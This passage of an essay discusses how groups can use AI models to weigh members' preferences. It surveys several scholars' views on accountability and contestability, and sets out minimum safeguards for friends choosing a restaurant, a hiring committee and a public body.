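Revel and Pénigaud's point about responsibility is harder to answer with tests. An official who explains a decision may be lying or fooling themselves, but other people can hold them to what they said. People can't hold a model to account in this way. A person could sign off on the model's decision and take responsibility for it, but if that person always signs because the model seems to know better, the group has the blind deference that Revel and Pénigaud warn against.

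Other writers are more open to letting a system weigh people's interests if the group controls the terms. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the people affected by a system should agree on minimum requirements and binding thresholds before anyone deploys it. They want each use authorised separately, so a group that lets a model pick restaurants has not also authorised it to pick employees. With tested limits of this kind, a model could weigh an allergy by context, and the group would still have grounds to stop using the model.

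Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the goal. They regard what people say they want as information about what matters to them, and think AI systems should instead follow standards that the people concerned have negotiated for each role and that nobody could reasonably reject. They allow that a single score may be good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. But even a narrow task can involve something people won't trade, as when Dev's allergy means he won't give up safety for better noodles. Where people have no agreed standard, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following norms that they would agree to. This leaves a model room to guess what those norms are, and its guess is hard to contest because there is no actual agreement to check it against.

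Conitzer and colleagues don't set one rule for all cases. They also mention that a group can split up, an option the other positions can overlook. If some people would hate the restaurant that most prefer, the group can go to two restaurants. Splitting up defeats the purpose of a birthday dinner, and a country can't easily have two versions of one law, but if a model always returns one answer, the group may miss a solution that everyone would accept.

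### Friends, a hiring committee and a public body

How strictly a group should apply the conditions depends on whether members can refuse the result, who bears the consequences, and how many people a mistake would affect. The table shows a reasonable minimum for three kinds of group.

| | Friends choosing dinner | Hiring committee | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model may do | Propose one restaurant | Organise members' assessments and point out conflicts | Summarise statements and draft options |
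| Who decides | The friends, by accepting or refusing | The committee, by a fixed rule | Officials, representatives or voters |
| Names, order and labels | Try a swap if an answer looks odd | Test before use, including candidates' names | Independent tests before use and after each update |
| Stakes | Rule out unsafe places, then discuss the rest | Written job criteria, with members' own wishes excluded | A public list, open to additions |
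| Contesting the result | Say so in the chat | Ask a person who knows the file | Appeal to a person with the power to change the result |

Friends can let the model weigh a good deal by context, since any of them can say no before the booking and the arguments against binding decisions therefore have little force. They should still insist that the model never picks a place where someone can't safely eat, and that it asks them when reasonable rules would give different answers. They can check the first condition with a few dozen invented dinners, but even 60 trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5 percent, so Dev should still phone the restaurant.

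A hiring committee is different because the candidate, who has the most at stake, isn't a member. Unanimity among the members doesn't settle who should get the job, and how much Cleo would enjoy working with someone is a poor measure of who deserves it. The members are more like judges than diners, so the model should treat their statements as evidence about the candidates. It can usefully point out that Ana praised a candidate's experience in a role that, according to Ben's notes, the candidate never held. If it also ranked the candidates, the committee might simply follow the ranking and give a rejected applicant an explanation that no member had relied on.

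The objections of Lazar and Manuali and of Revel and Pénigaud apply in full to a public body. Residents can't opt out of a decision about their benefits or their street, and they don't know each other well enough to spot false or missing claims. Low violation rates are also less reassuring at this scale. If an office makes 10,000 decisions a year, a 1 percent violation rate affects 100 people, and a good average doesn't satisfy what the office owes each of them.

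Such a body can still use a model to read 400 statements that no official would have time to read carefully. It should first test how the model handles minorities. Revel and Pénigaud propose writing deliberately unbalanced sets of statements and measuring whether the summaries exaggerate the majority's share. A town could submit 380 invented messages in favour of a new playground and 20 from wheelchair users who couldn't get through the gate, then check whether the summary mentions the access problem.
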